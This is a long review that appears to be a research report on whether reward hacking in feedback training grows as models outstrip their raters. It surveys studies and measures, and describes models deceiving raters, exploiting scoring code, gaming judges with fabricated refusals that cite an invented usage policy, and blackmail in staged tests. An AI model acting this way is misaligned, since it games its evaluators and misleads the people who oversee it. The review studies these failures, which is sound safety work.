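# Testing whether feedback-training failures grow with the capability gap between model and rater

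## What the two sides predict and what would count as a test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it, and variants in which another AI model does the judging, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Its known weakness is that a model can learn to win approval without doing the task well. Researchers disagree about what happens to this weakness once models become more capable than their raters. Pessimists expect it to grow with the capability gap, while optimists expect it to fade as models, data and raters improve. Some recent work suggests that it depends on the rater's own quality rather than on the gap.

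### Feedback training and its three rewards

The training has three steps. First, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and a rater scores or compares them. Second, developers replace the rater with a stand-in, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply. The stand-in is either a reward model, which learns to predict ratings, or an AI judge, a language model that reads each output and scores it. Third, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. AI judges are now routine. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a standard method in which an AI usually evaluates the model's actions against a written specification, and the training rewards them accordingly.

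In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three rewards that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developers want, such as a correct program. Human approval is the verdict of a real person with limited time. The training reward is the number the algorithm receives from the stand-in for the human.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest sum of any run of neighbouring entries. A rater with ten minutes tries [1, 2, 3], which should give 6, and [2, −1, 3], which should give 4. A program that starts its running maximum at zero passes both tests, but it returns 0 for [−3, −1, −2], where the right answer is −1. The program is wrong, yet the rater approves it, and it gets the full training reward if the stand-in has learned to reward what raters approve. This resembles Wen and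 colleagues' pilot, in which student evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers therefore set a training reward that a program received whenever it passed the two simplest tests available.

Feedback training can fail because the rater misses an error, so that approval departs from true quality, or because the stand-in for the rater is a poor copy, so that the training reward departs from approval. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples of the second failure, such as a policy repeating rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score. Any person would reject such text at a glance, so the failure reveals little about the limits of human raters. The zero-start program does reveal something about those limits, because a careful person approved it. When an AI judge does all the rating, its approval is the training reward,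 so the two kinds of failure can no longer be distinguished. Most of the experiments on the question have this form, which makes them cheap to run but makes their results hard to apply to human raters.

To catch the zero-start program, experimenters need a gold label, the best available verdict on an output, which they keep out of training. For programs, it can be a long suite of hidden tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove it. Beginners, for example, also make the zero-start mistake. The worrying case is a policy that wins approval more often after training without a matching improvement on the gold label. Below, "evaluator exploitation" means this unmatched rise in approval.

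### An exchange from 2023

A short exchange under *AGI in sight* (2023), a post from the AI-safety company Conjecture, contains much of the later argument. The post claimed that RLHF had not worked well, since models remained unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent, and that stronger models would misbehave more egregiously because more optimization pushes towards more extreme edge cases. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, disagreed. He replied that these failures mostly come from models' limited ability to predict which responses a human would rate highly, and that they were shrinking fast as models got smarter. But he also called RLHF "obviously inadequate" for really powerful models, in part because human evaluators will eventually be unable to understand the consequences of proposed actions.

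Both sides can draw on the comment. A weak policy writes a program that crashes on [1, 2, 3]; the rater sees the crash and withholds approval, and a stronger policy stops making the mistake. But a policy that better predicts the rater's verdict still has no reason to change the zero-start program. Together, the two halves of the comment suggest that failures fall while models are still learning what raters like, then stop falling, or rise, where raters can no longer follow the models' work.

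### Why exploitation might grow with the gap

Pessimists argue that training gives the same reward to a correct program and to a wrong one whose errors the rater misses, and so makes both more common. A stronger policy can produce more of these missed errors, including subtle ones that a weaker policy would never have found, while the rater is no better at catching them. If correct programs are hard to produce, missed errors are the easier way to earn reward. The argument also assumes, though its defenders do not always say so, that as the policy improves, its supply of wrong programs that pass grows faster than its supply of correct ones.

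In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that oversight of weaker systems is manageable because a person can read the transcript, see the fault and fix it. This no longer works when the system is smarter than its overseer, because the faults may be too subtle to catch, and then there is no ground truth to correct the training against. In the running example, nobody on the team would know that lists of negative numbers matter. Hubinger also held, in November 2025, that models had not reached this point. He wrote that AI help was useful because transcripts were long, but that humans could in principle oversee everything in them. Someone with this view can therefore accept all the good results from existing models and still expect failures when the capability gap is large.

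Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the worry into a theorem. They describe an output's quality by N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all of them and behaves as if dimension i had the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is how much the developers value the dimension, rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the developers' real aim. Dimensions the evaluation does not cover lose weight relative to all the others. "Correct on lists of negative numbers" would be one such dimension. The policy puts too little effort into these dimensions, so the result has lower true quality than the same total effort could have produced.

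Wang and Huang model the growth of the problem by counting an agent's tools. Because tools can interact in pairs, an agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 quality dimensions, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If α = 0.2 and the developers maintain one check per tool, the formula gives 19 dimensions for ten tools, and the checks cover 53% of them. For a hundred tools it gives 1,090 dimensions, and coverage drops to 9%. Coverage tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

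This supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. The result depends on the number of tools, and the model has no separate variable for the rater's skill, so the result is not directly about a gap in ability. The proof that distortion grows as coverage falls refers back to the earlier proposition, which shows that a loss exists but not how its size varies with coverage. Whether the condition on spending holds is an empirical question, since evaluation may become cheap enough to keep up if models can write the checks.

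Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the gap prediction outright in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that exploitation of an AI judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. Raters would then routinely be weaker than the models they judge.

Pessimists also have an answer to the hope that these failures will disappear as models become more capable. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reported that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though, when asked, they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists reward-hacking rates for one task of 80% with the original prompt, 70% after a plain request not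 to reward hack, and 95% after a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. These differences may be noise, but clear requests did not end the behaviour. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models misbehave because they don't understand what people want. They don't show how failures change with the capability gap between model and rater, though, because the models exploited scoring code and nobody varied the strength of a rater.

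### Why it might shrink

Optimists reply that a stronger policy can more often earn its reward with correct answers. If it can write the correct function, it doesn't need the faulty one. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares scores on visible tests with scores on held-out tests. Strong and weak models alike nearly saturate the visible tests, but the weaker models' scores drop much more on the held-out ones. This gap shrinks as general ability rises, as measured roughly by a multiple-choice knowledge test, although even the strongest models keep some of it. This is what one would expect if the supply of correct answers grows faster than the supply of errors that pass. However, the comparison is between finished models, which differ in much besides ability. Lambert mentions a more technical benefit of size, which is that a bigger policy can raise its reward while moving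 less far from its starting point, and so has fewer chances to drift into outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

Raters can also get help. Someone who cannot write the fast version of the running-sum function can still write a slow one that tries every possible run, and compare the two on ten thousand random lists. This would expose the zero-start error within seconds. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has long relied on checking being easier than producing, and in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* he claims that this holds for academic research too, including alignment research. If he is right, the relevant comparison is between the policy's skill at producing and the rater's skill at checking, and a rater who programs less well than the policy can still check at least as well as the policy produces. Stronger models can also do some of the checking. Kenton and colleagues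 expect training by debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticises each answer before the judge rules, to have a better chance of scaling than other remedies, because the help improves along with the policy.

Better data is the remaining hope, and optimists cite experience to support it. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning hacked test cases and lied, but that models improved markedly over six months of 2025, from Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May to Opus 4.5 in November. Simple measures had large effects. For example, his team reduced the rate of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, such as blackmail in staged scenarios, to essentially zero by making some training examples, some prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model.

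Leike's measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and a second grades the transcript. He calls it very imperfect. It also shares a weakness with feedback training, because a grader that misses subtle faults would record their spread as progress. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this might happen when developers feed a monitor's verdicts back into training. The policy adapts to the improved oversight, and the remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to detect. According to the survey, this cycle is especially visible when the evaluator is weaker than the policy.

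The two camps disagree less about large capability gaps than their titles suggest. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce, and that many current methods will work less well once they cannot. He plans to avoid large gaps by building a model that is about as good as people at alignment research, whose work people can still check, and letting it take on the harder problem. Hubinger also supports automating the research, but expects some of the hard problems to arise before the automation is complete.

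They differ from the computer scientist Boaz Barak on a matter of fact. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak holds that models have arguably already passed the level at which reliable human supervision can secure safety, and that alignment has kept improving anyway, with models monitoring other models. If he is right, the gap is already positive and the feared plateau has not appeared. If Hubinger's description from a few months earlier is right, the improvement came before models outgrew human supervision, so it has no bearing on the forecast. Neither Barak nor Hubinger measures the gap. By September 2026, Pachocki was writing that machine intelligence had begun to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways. He judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still warned that alignment might not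 progress sufficiently faster than intelligence.

### Why the gap might not matter

Both camps assume that the policy's strength has some effect on exploitation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, most clearly sets out the alternative to what he calls the gap account. Under the gap account, the difference between policy and judge determines how fast and how far training exploits the judge. Under the judge account, the judge alone determines this. An AI judge that sees no reference answer scores plausibility, and it would accept some wrong answers from the first step of training. Training moves the policy toward those answers. The range of wrong answers accepted depends on the judge, and on this view even a modestly capable policy learns to produce them.

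*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of a common training algorithm. It assumes a checker that accepts wrong outputs at one fixed rate and rejects right ones at another. J is 1 minus the sum of these rates, and the advantage that training gives right outputs over wrong ones is J/σ, where σ measures the spread of rewards. Training improves the policy if J is positive, makes it worse if J is negative, and has no direction if J is zero. The policy's current success rate enters only through σ, which is positive whenever rewards vary, so it can change the speed of learning but not its direction. For example, a rater that accepts 30% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones has J = 0.6 regardless of who writes the programs.

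The weak point is the assumption that the error rate is fixed. A real rater's errors have causes, so the rate depends on what the policy writes. Once a policy regularly writes zero-start programs, a rater who never tries negative lists will accept far more than 30% of its wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of work on faulty verifiers, concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly delay learning, while false acceptances that the policy can trigger produce plateaus or collapse. The policy's ability could therefore matter, because a stronger policy might be better at finding errors. But the exploitable errors might also be so easy to find that extra ability adds nothing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits this second possibility. With one weak verifier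 and policies of three sizes, the share of newly granted credit that was undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.

### What a test has to vary

To test whether a drug's harm grows with the dose, pharmacologists compare several doses, because a single patient who took the drug and fell ill cannot show a trend. Researchers can use this dose-response design for any cause by setting the cause at several levels, holding everything else constant, and measuring how the effect changes. Feedback training is harder to test this way because it has two doses, the ability of the policy and the ability of the rater, and the gap is the difference between them.

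The rival predictions can be written most simply as E = a + bP − cR, where E is evaluator exploitation and P and R are the abilities of the policy and the rater on a common scale. The real relationship may not be linear, but this form is enough to show what we need to learn from the data. On the gap account, b and c are equal and positive, so raising P by one point has the same effect as lowering R by one point. On the judge account, b is zero. If able policies earn approval by being right, as the optimists claim, b is negative. The table applies each view to invented numbers. The coefficients b and c are 5, 0 or −5, as the view requires, and the value of a is chosen so that every view fits the same first experiment.

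| View | Policy 6, rater 4 | Policy 6, rater 5 | Policy 8, rater 4 | Policy 8, rater 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap account | 20 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Judge account | 20 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Able policies earn approval honestly | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

A single demonstration corresponds to the first column. Even a well-designed one, with real people, a clean gold label and a comparison before and after training, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, yields only one number, which cannot determine the equation's three unknowns. The second column covers experiments that vary only the rater. These cannot distinguish the two views, however steep the slope they find, because both predict that a better rater reduces exploitation. Their predictions differ when the policy changes under the same rater, or when both policy and rater change but the gap stays constant.

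For this reason, Wang argues that finding out whether exploitation depends on the gap or on the judge requires a crossed design, which pairs several policies with several judges and includes pairs with similar gaps but different judges. He records how soon in training exploitation passes a set level (its onset) and the level at which it settles (its plateau). If the gap account is right, the onset should be earlier and the plateau higher wherever the policy's lead is larger. If the judge account is right, both should depend on the judge, whichever policy it is paired with.

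Optimists and pessimists also disagree partly because they measure different slopes. Pessimists usually imagine a stronger policy with the same rater, while optimists usually look at successive releases, where the raters, data and remedies improve too. In the equation, the change from one release to the next is b times the policy's gain minus c times the rater's gain, which can be negative even if b is positive. Leike's improving models are therefore compatible with the gap account if the means of rating improved faster than the models. Comparisons between different models are also hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a sibling with added reinforcement learning, but draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such cross-model rates. The two models received different doses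 of training.

The range of gaps tested also matters. If Christiano, Hubinger and Leike are right that the trouble begins where raters can no longer follow the work, exploitation could stay flat or fall over a wide range of small gaps and then rise, so a gentle slope at small gaps would not refute them. Experimenters cannot wait for models that nobody can check, because they need a gold label to measure exploitation. They therefore weaken the rater on purpose, using a smaller judge or a person short of time, on tasks where somebody else knows the answer.

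## How the gap and the exploitation are measured

The equation E = a + bP − cR requires values for the policy's ability (P), the rater's ability (R) and exploitation (E). Experimenters can't measure any of these directly, so they use proxies, and the choice of proxies can determine the result. The same policy and rater can have a positive gap on one measure and a negative gap on another, and the same training run can show exploitation rising or falling depending on the measure.

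### Size, solving and judging

The crudest measure of the gap is the ratio of the two models' parameter counts (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network). It is easy to compute, and within one family of models the larger one is usually more able. The ratio is unreliable between families. Wang paired a policy of 1.5 billion parameters with a judge of 0.6 billion from a newer family. Although the policy was two and a half times the size of the judge, it solved 61% of a set of school mathematics problems and the judge solved 58.5%.

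Solving accuracy is a better guide, but the policy's accuracy changes during training. When Kenton and colleagues gave their judge the policy's task, it solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and quickly passed it. A gap measured before training would therefore have had the wrong sign for the period that mattered, after the policy had passed the judge.

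A rater also has to judge answers rather than produce them, and Leike is optimistic because he expects judging to be easier. But for AI judges that see no reference answer, the ability to judge an answer seems closely tied to the ability to produce one. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning passes on from an AI judge, cites evidence that such judges struggle with questions they cannot answer themselves. Kenton and colleagues suggest one reason. If a judge has to rule only on the final answer, finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't tell it whether that answer is wrong, so it may have to solve the problem from scratch.

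Judging skill can be tested directly. Wang uses the AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. His gap is the judge's lead over the policy. With the sign reversed, so that a positive number means a stronger policy, it is

gap = logit(policy's accuracy) − logit(judge's AUC), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

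The 0.6-billion judge had an AUC of 0.70 on this policy's answers, which gives 0.45 − 0.86 = −0.41. The policy is larger than the judge and has slightly higher solving accuracy, but it trails the judge by this formula.

The sign of this gap means little because policy accuracy and judge AUC are not on a common scale. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a policy that solves half its problems has an accuracy of 0.5, yet the formula treats the two as equal. Comparing the gap across pairings is safer, but a judge's AUC depends on which policy's answers it reads. One of Wang's judges had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.81 on the larger policy's. Changing P while keeping the same rater may therefore also change R slightly.

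Tests on a fixed set of answers can also miss what happens in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Fine-tuning made the difference in how well the two kinds agreed with a reference evaluator much smaller. But they behaved very differently when used to train policies, which soon learned to exploit the judges that did not reason. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a checklist judge that is less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trains better policies.

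### Elo ratings and the two-plateau model

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put overseers and the models they oversee on one scale. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used them to model oversight as a contest. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one contest in eleven.

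The model separates general ability from skill at a particular kind of oversight. Each AI model has a general rating g, plus one rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the opponent. Skill depends on general ability as follows:

- E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Below g₁ a model cannot do the task, and a little more ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and g₂ each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the task. Above g₂ the model already plays as well as the task allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. All three parts of this curve appeared in a toy counting game, where scores stopped rising once models had found the best strategy. For other tasks, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to decide how much of the curve the data supported.

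The general gap alone does not determine the outcome, because the skill curves have plateaus and the two roles can have different slopes. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that overseer and opponent share one curve. If both models are on the slope, an overseer 200 general points behind is 100 points behind in skill and wins 36% of contests. If both are above g₂, the same gap has no effect and the overseer wins half. When the roles have different slopes and the overseer's is steeper, raising both models' general scores by the same amount helps the overseer, although the general gap stays the same.

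Engels and colleagues applied the model to debate, in which two AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds and a judge picks the winner. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat as theirs increased. This corresponds to b = 0 in the equation, as the judge account predicts. But Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because each persuasive debater faces another arguing the opposite side. A policy under ordinary feedback training has no such opponent.

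The study used the fitted lines to calculate how well debate would work as nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, the calculated success rate is 51.7% at a general gap of 400 points. This offers almost no reassurance, since a judge that picks sides at random wins 50% of single debates. The figure is also an extrapolation, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart.

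These numbers come from contests between finished models, which Engels and colleagues prompted to play roles without training them further. They would have preferred to fine-tune the models, but many were proprietary. A policy that loses most debates today could learn to win them with training.

The general ratings have another drawback here because they come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote. Engels and colleagues call the ratings imperfect and suspect that, at the lower end, they partly reflect human preferences instead of intelligence. If training teaches models to win undeserved approval, it should also raise their Arena ratings, and the measured gap would then include some of the effect it is supposed to explain.

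### From verdicts to a measure of exploitation

Suppose a rater approves or rejects each output, and a gold label then shows whether the verdict was right. This gives four counts: correct outputs approved (TP), wrong outputs approved (FP), wrong outputs rejected (TN) and correct outputs rejected (FN).

The simplest response measure is the share of outputs the rater approves minus the share that are correct. Evaluator exploitation is then a rise in this difference during training. If the rater approves FP wrong outputs and rejects FN correct ones out of N, the difference is (FP − FN)/N, so the two kinds of error cancel. For example, it is zero when a rater approves 100 wrong programs and rejects 100 correct ones. The difference also rises when a policy learns to explain its correct programs more clearly and the rater stops rejecting them, although this is not a failure.

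The false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), avoids this because it is calculated only over wrong outputs. An AI judge usually returns a score, so the rate requires a cut-off. Wang sets the cut-off before training, at the score where the judge accepts 80% of correct answers, and keeps it fixed.

Judges differ in how lenient they are to begin with. To compare them, Wang's crossed experiment on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, uses the fooled fraction

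h = (FPR − FPR at start) / (1 − FPR at start).

If a judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 60%, it has risen by half of the 80 percentage points available, so h = 0.5. A rise from 50% to 75% also gives h = 0.5. The measure is designed to remove the starting level, which loses information that matters for some questions. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers both before and after training has h = 0, although it provides almost no supervision.

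Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment with Gemini models uses the Matthews correlation between verdict and truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The correlation between verdicts and truth is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in this correlation over training. They prefer it to the judge's plain accuracy because it uses all four counts (right and wrong acceptances, right and wrong rejections), picks up errors in both directions, and is less distorted when most answers are correct or most are wrong. Some distortion remains, though. If a rater always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the correlation falls from 0.59 to 0.49 when the policy improves from 40% to 90% correct, even though the rater's error rates haven't changed.

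Wang defines onset as the first step where h stays at or above a threshold for two consecutive five-step windows, and the plateau as the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Both measures depend on his choice of threshold or averaging window. His main threshold of 0.5 was just above the plateau under his strongest judge, so several runs against that judge never crossed it. He also reports onset at a threshold of 0.3. Under another judge, h kept rising after step 150, so the average was not really a plateau.

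Onset can be measured in training steps or in KL divergence, which is how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. How much a policy learns in a step depends on the training settings. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy's solutions, so a step of debate is not equivalent to a step of their baseline. In the first stage of Wang's study, onset differed between two judges by a factor of about 3 to 4.5 when he counted steps and about 2.5 when he used KL.

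The last measure is whether gold quality peaks and then declines. If correctness rises and then falls while the reward keeps climbing, the policy is overoptimizing, and this can be seen without counting approvals. But the pattern requires an initial improvement, and Wang says he does not measure overoptimization in this sense because accuracy in his runs barely rose before exploitation set in. Flat accuracy can also mean that the training was too short to teach anything, so he repeated the training with the gold label as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points and the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so he can attribute the flat accuracy to the judge only for the larger policy.

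Kenton and colleagues also use a gold-reward control as a ceiling. They express a remedy's benefit as (peak with the remedy − peak without it) / (peak with gold reward − peak without it).

### One run with two readings

The measures can give opposite results. In the invented run below, a policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 90% while the rater's false-positive rate rises from 30% to 80%. The rater accepts 90% of correct answers throughout.

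| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 90% |
| Approved answers | 54% | 89% |
| Approval minus correctness | +14 points | −1 point |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all answers | 18% | 8% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 80% |
| Fooled fraction | 0 | 0.71 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.59 | 0.10 |

At the start, 60% of answers are wrong and the rater accepts 30% of those errors, so 18% of all answers are accepted errors. By the end, only 10% of answers are wrong but the rater accepts 80% of them, which makes 8% of all answers. Someone who receives an answer is now less than half as likely to receive an accepted error, even though the rater's catch rate has fallen from 70% to 20%. Which figure matters more depends partly on how much harm an error does. If the late errors do more than 2.25 times as much damage as the early ones, harm per answer has risen.

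There was no evaluator exploitation by the definition used here, because correctness rose by 50 points and approval by only 35. The false-positive rate could have risen without the policy learning anything about the rater. Suppose the first thousand answers contained 500 programs that crash, of which the rater accepted 20%, and 100 with subtle faults, of which it accepted 80%. The rater then accepted 180 of the 600 errors, or 30%. If training removes the crashes and leaves the subtle faults untouched, the rate rises to 80% and h is 0.71. The remaining errors are hard to catch, as pessimists fear, but training has not made them more persuasive.

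Experimenters can partly control for this by following the same problems through training. Wang recomputed h on 324 problems that both his policies had failed in every sample before training, and the values stayed close to those for all problems. A change in which problems the policies fail is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the kinds of mistakes they make on those problems may still have changed.

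Averages can also hide exploitation. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) trained small models and compared their answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. It counted a prompt as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while an outside AI judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed hacking but the averages did not. Some of these cases are probably noise, because any change in score counted, however small. In the most aggressively trained setting, 37 of 256 comparisons met the definition of hacking. Both scores rose in 26, both fell in 27, and the reward model's score fell while the judge's rose in 30. Scores that moved independently would give a similar spread.

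### Checkable answers and learned judges

All these measures assume that the gold label is right. The safest label is an answer that a program can check, but even that can be wrong. Wang first counted an answer as correct only if it followed a required marker. Some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so their correct answers were counted as wrong, and those the judges accepted looked like successful deception. He switched to a lenient rule that falls back on the last number in the text. In an audit of 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the lenient rule had marked wrong, 17 were correct. They gave the right number in a sentence, followed by another number, as in "240 oysters in 2 hours".

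Test suites have similar faults. One problem in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, had an incorrect test case, so it was debatable whether AI judges had misjudged the solutions. A correct final answer can also rest on flawed reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues point out, so a checkable label may cover only part of what the developers want. But people can find such faults by checking each answer against the problem.

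Essays and medical advice can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers often use a stronger AI model as the gold evaluator. This is weaker evidence because the policy may learn to fool the gold evaluator along with the rater. This happened to Liu and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as their gold evaluator. They had already added a rule to its instructions to guard against outputs designed to win high scores. Policies trained against reasoning judges still earned very high scores from it with a fixed routine of refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

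The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of a public benchmark, where a policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If either judge provides the gold label, measured quality rises with reward and exploitation is counted as success. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the outputs.

A panel of evaluators helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used three frontier judges from different families, calibrated against medical and science experts, but does not rule out failures that the panel shares with the training judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has the same weakness because it grades both the training judges and the finished policies with one set of reference judges. It acknowledges that shared biases could matter as the policies'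 outputs change. Combining reward models has been only a partial fix, according to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, in part because the models' errors overlap.

Agreement between evaluators therefore doesn't prove that they are accurate. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had two AI judges decide whether agents had cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. But in a sample of 25 hard cases, each judge matched the human label in only 19. The judges agreed with each other in 23 of those cases, and matched the human label in only 18 of the 23. The sample deliberately favoured disputed runs, so these figures understate the judges' general accuracy.

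Evaluators can also disagree about whether exploitation occurred. Abahana gave two AI judges from different companies the same instruction, to rate helpfulness from 1 to 10. In the most aggressively trained setting, one judge's score rose while the other's fell in 9.4% of comparisons. Results also depend on what the evaluator is asked. In the rubric study, strong training judges greatly reduced the credit that the panel considered undeserved. Yet *Checking the Checkers* reports that when judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policies covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise.

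Errors in the gold label bias the estimated slope, b, most when they vary with the policy or the rater. If stronger policies are better at finding outputs that fool both the rater and a learned gold evaluator, the evaluator will undercount exploitation most for the strongest policies, and the estimate of b will be too small. Errors in reading checkable answers can make it too large. Of the 17 correct answers that Wang's lenient rule had marked wrong, 12 came from a single pairing, the larger policy with the strongest judge. Correcting these errors lowered that pairing's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37 and changed no other plateau by more than 0.007.

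## Stronger models under an unchanged evaluator

The most direct way to estimate b, the effect of the policy's ability, is to train policies of different strengths against one evaluator. Researchers began doing this in 2022, first with written reward formulas in simulators and then with reward models. More recently they have compared released language models on test suites and games. Stronger models exploit the evaluator more in some of these studies, less in others, and about equally in the rest.

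### Faulty reward formulas

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulators: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulator they defined the reward they wanted (the true reward) and one or more faulty substitutes (proxies), nine proxies in all. They trained agents on a proxy and then measured the agents' true reward. They kept each proxy fixed while increasing the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

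| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | No |
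| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

The third row is the clearest case. The agent controls a few cars that have to merge from a ramp onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many drivers on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stranded. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions, and warn that there is little sign of them beforehand in the results from smaller networks.

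The COVID-19 agents changed in a similar way. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging, which the proxy didn't measure. In Riverraid, however, larger networks earned more of the true reward, which was the game's own points. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and survived longer.

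Enlarging the network is only one way to make an agent stronger. Pan and colleagues also gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, which left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. They gave COVID-19 agents better information through more testing for infections, which tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that under-penalised jerky movement first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although larger networks had caused no such fall under that kind of proxy. An estimate of b can therefore depend on how the experimenter makes the agent stronger.

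These experiments show that greater ability can increase exploitation when the evaluator stays fixed. They don't test the gap account, because the evaluator was a formula, which has no skill for the agent to exceed. The fault lay in the formula the designers wrote, not in anyone's judgment of the agent's behavior, since a designer who watched the stopped cars would have seen the problem at once. It is debatable whether the insulin case involved a fault at all. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, at a higher expected cost. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure from the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a richer patient might prefer it.

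In most of the simulators, agents exploited the difference between the proxy and the true reward even though the two were strongly correlated, which suggests that a strong correlation doesn't make an imperfect evaluator good enough. The researchers also built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a small, trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

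### The overoptimization curve

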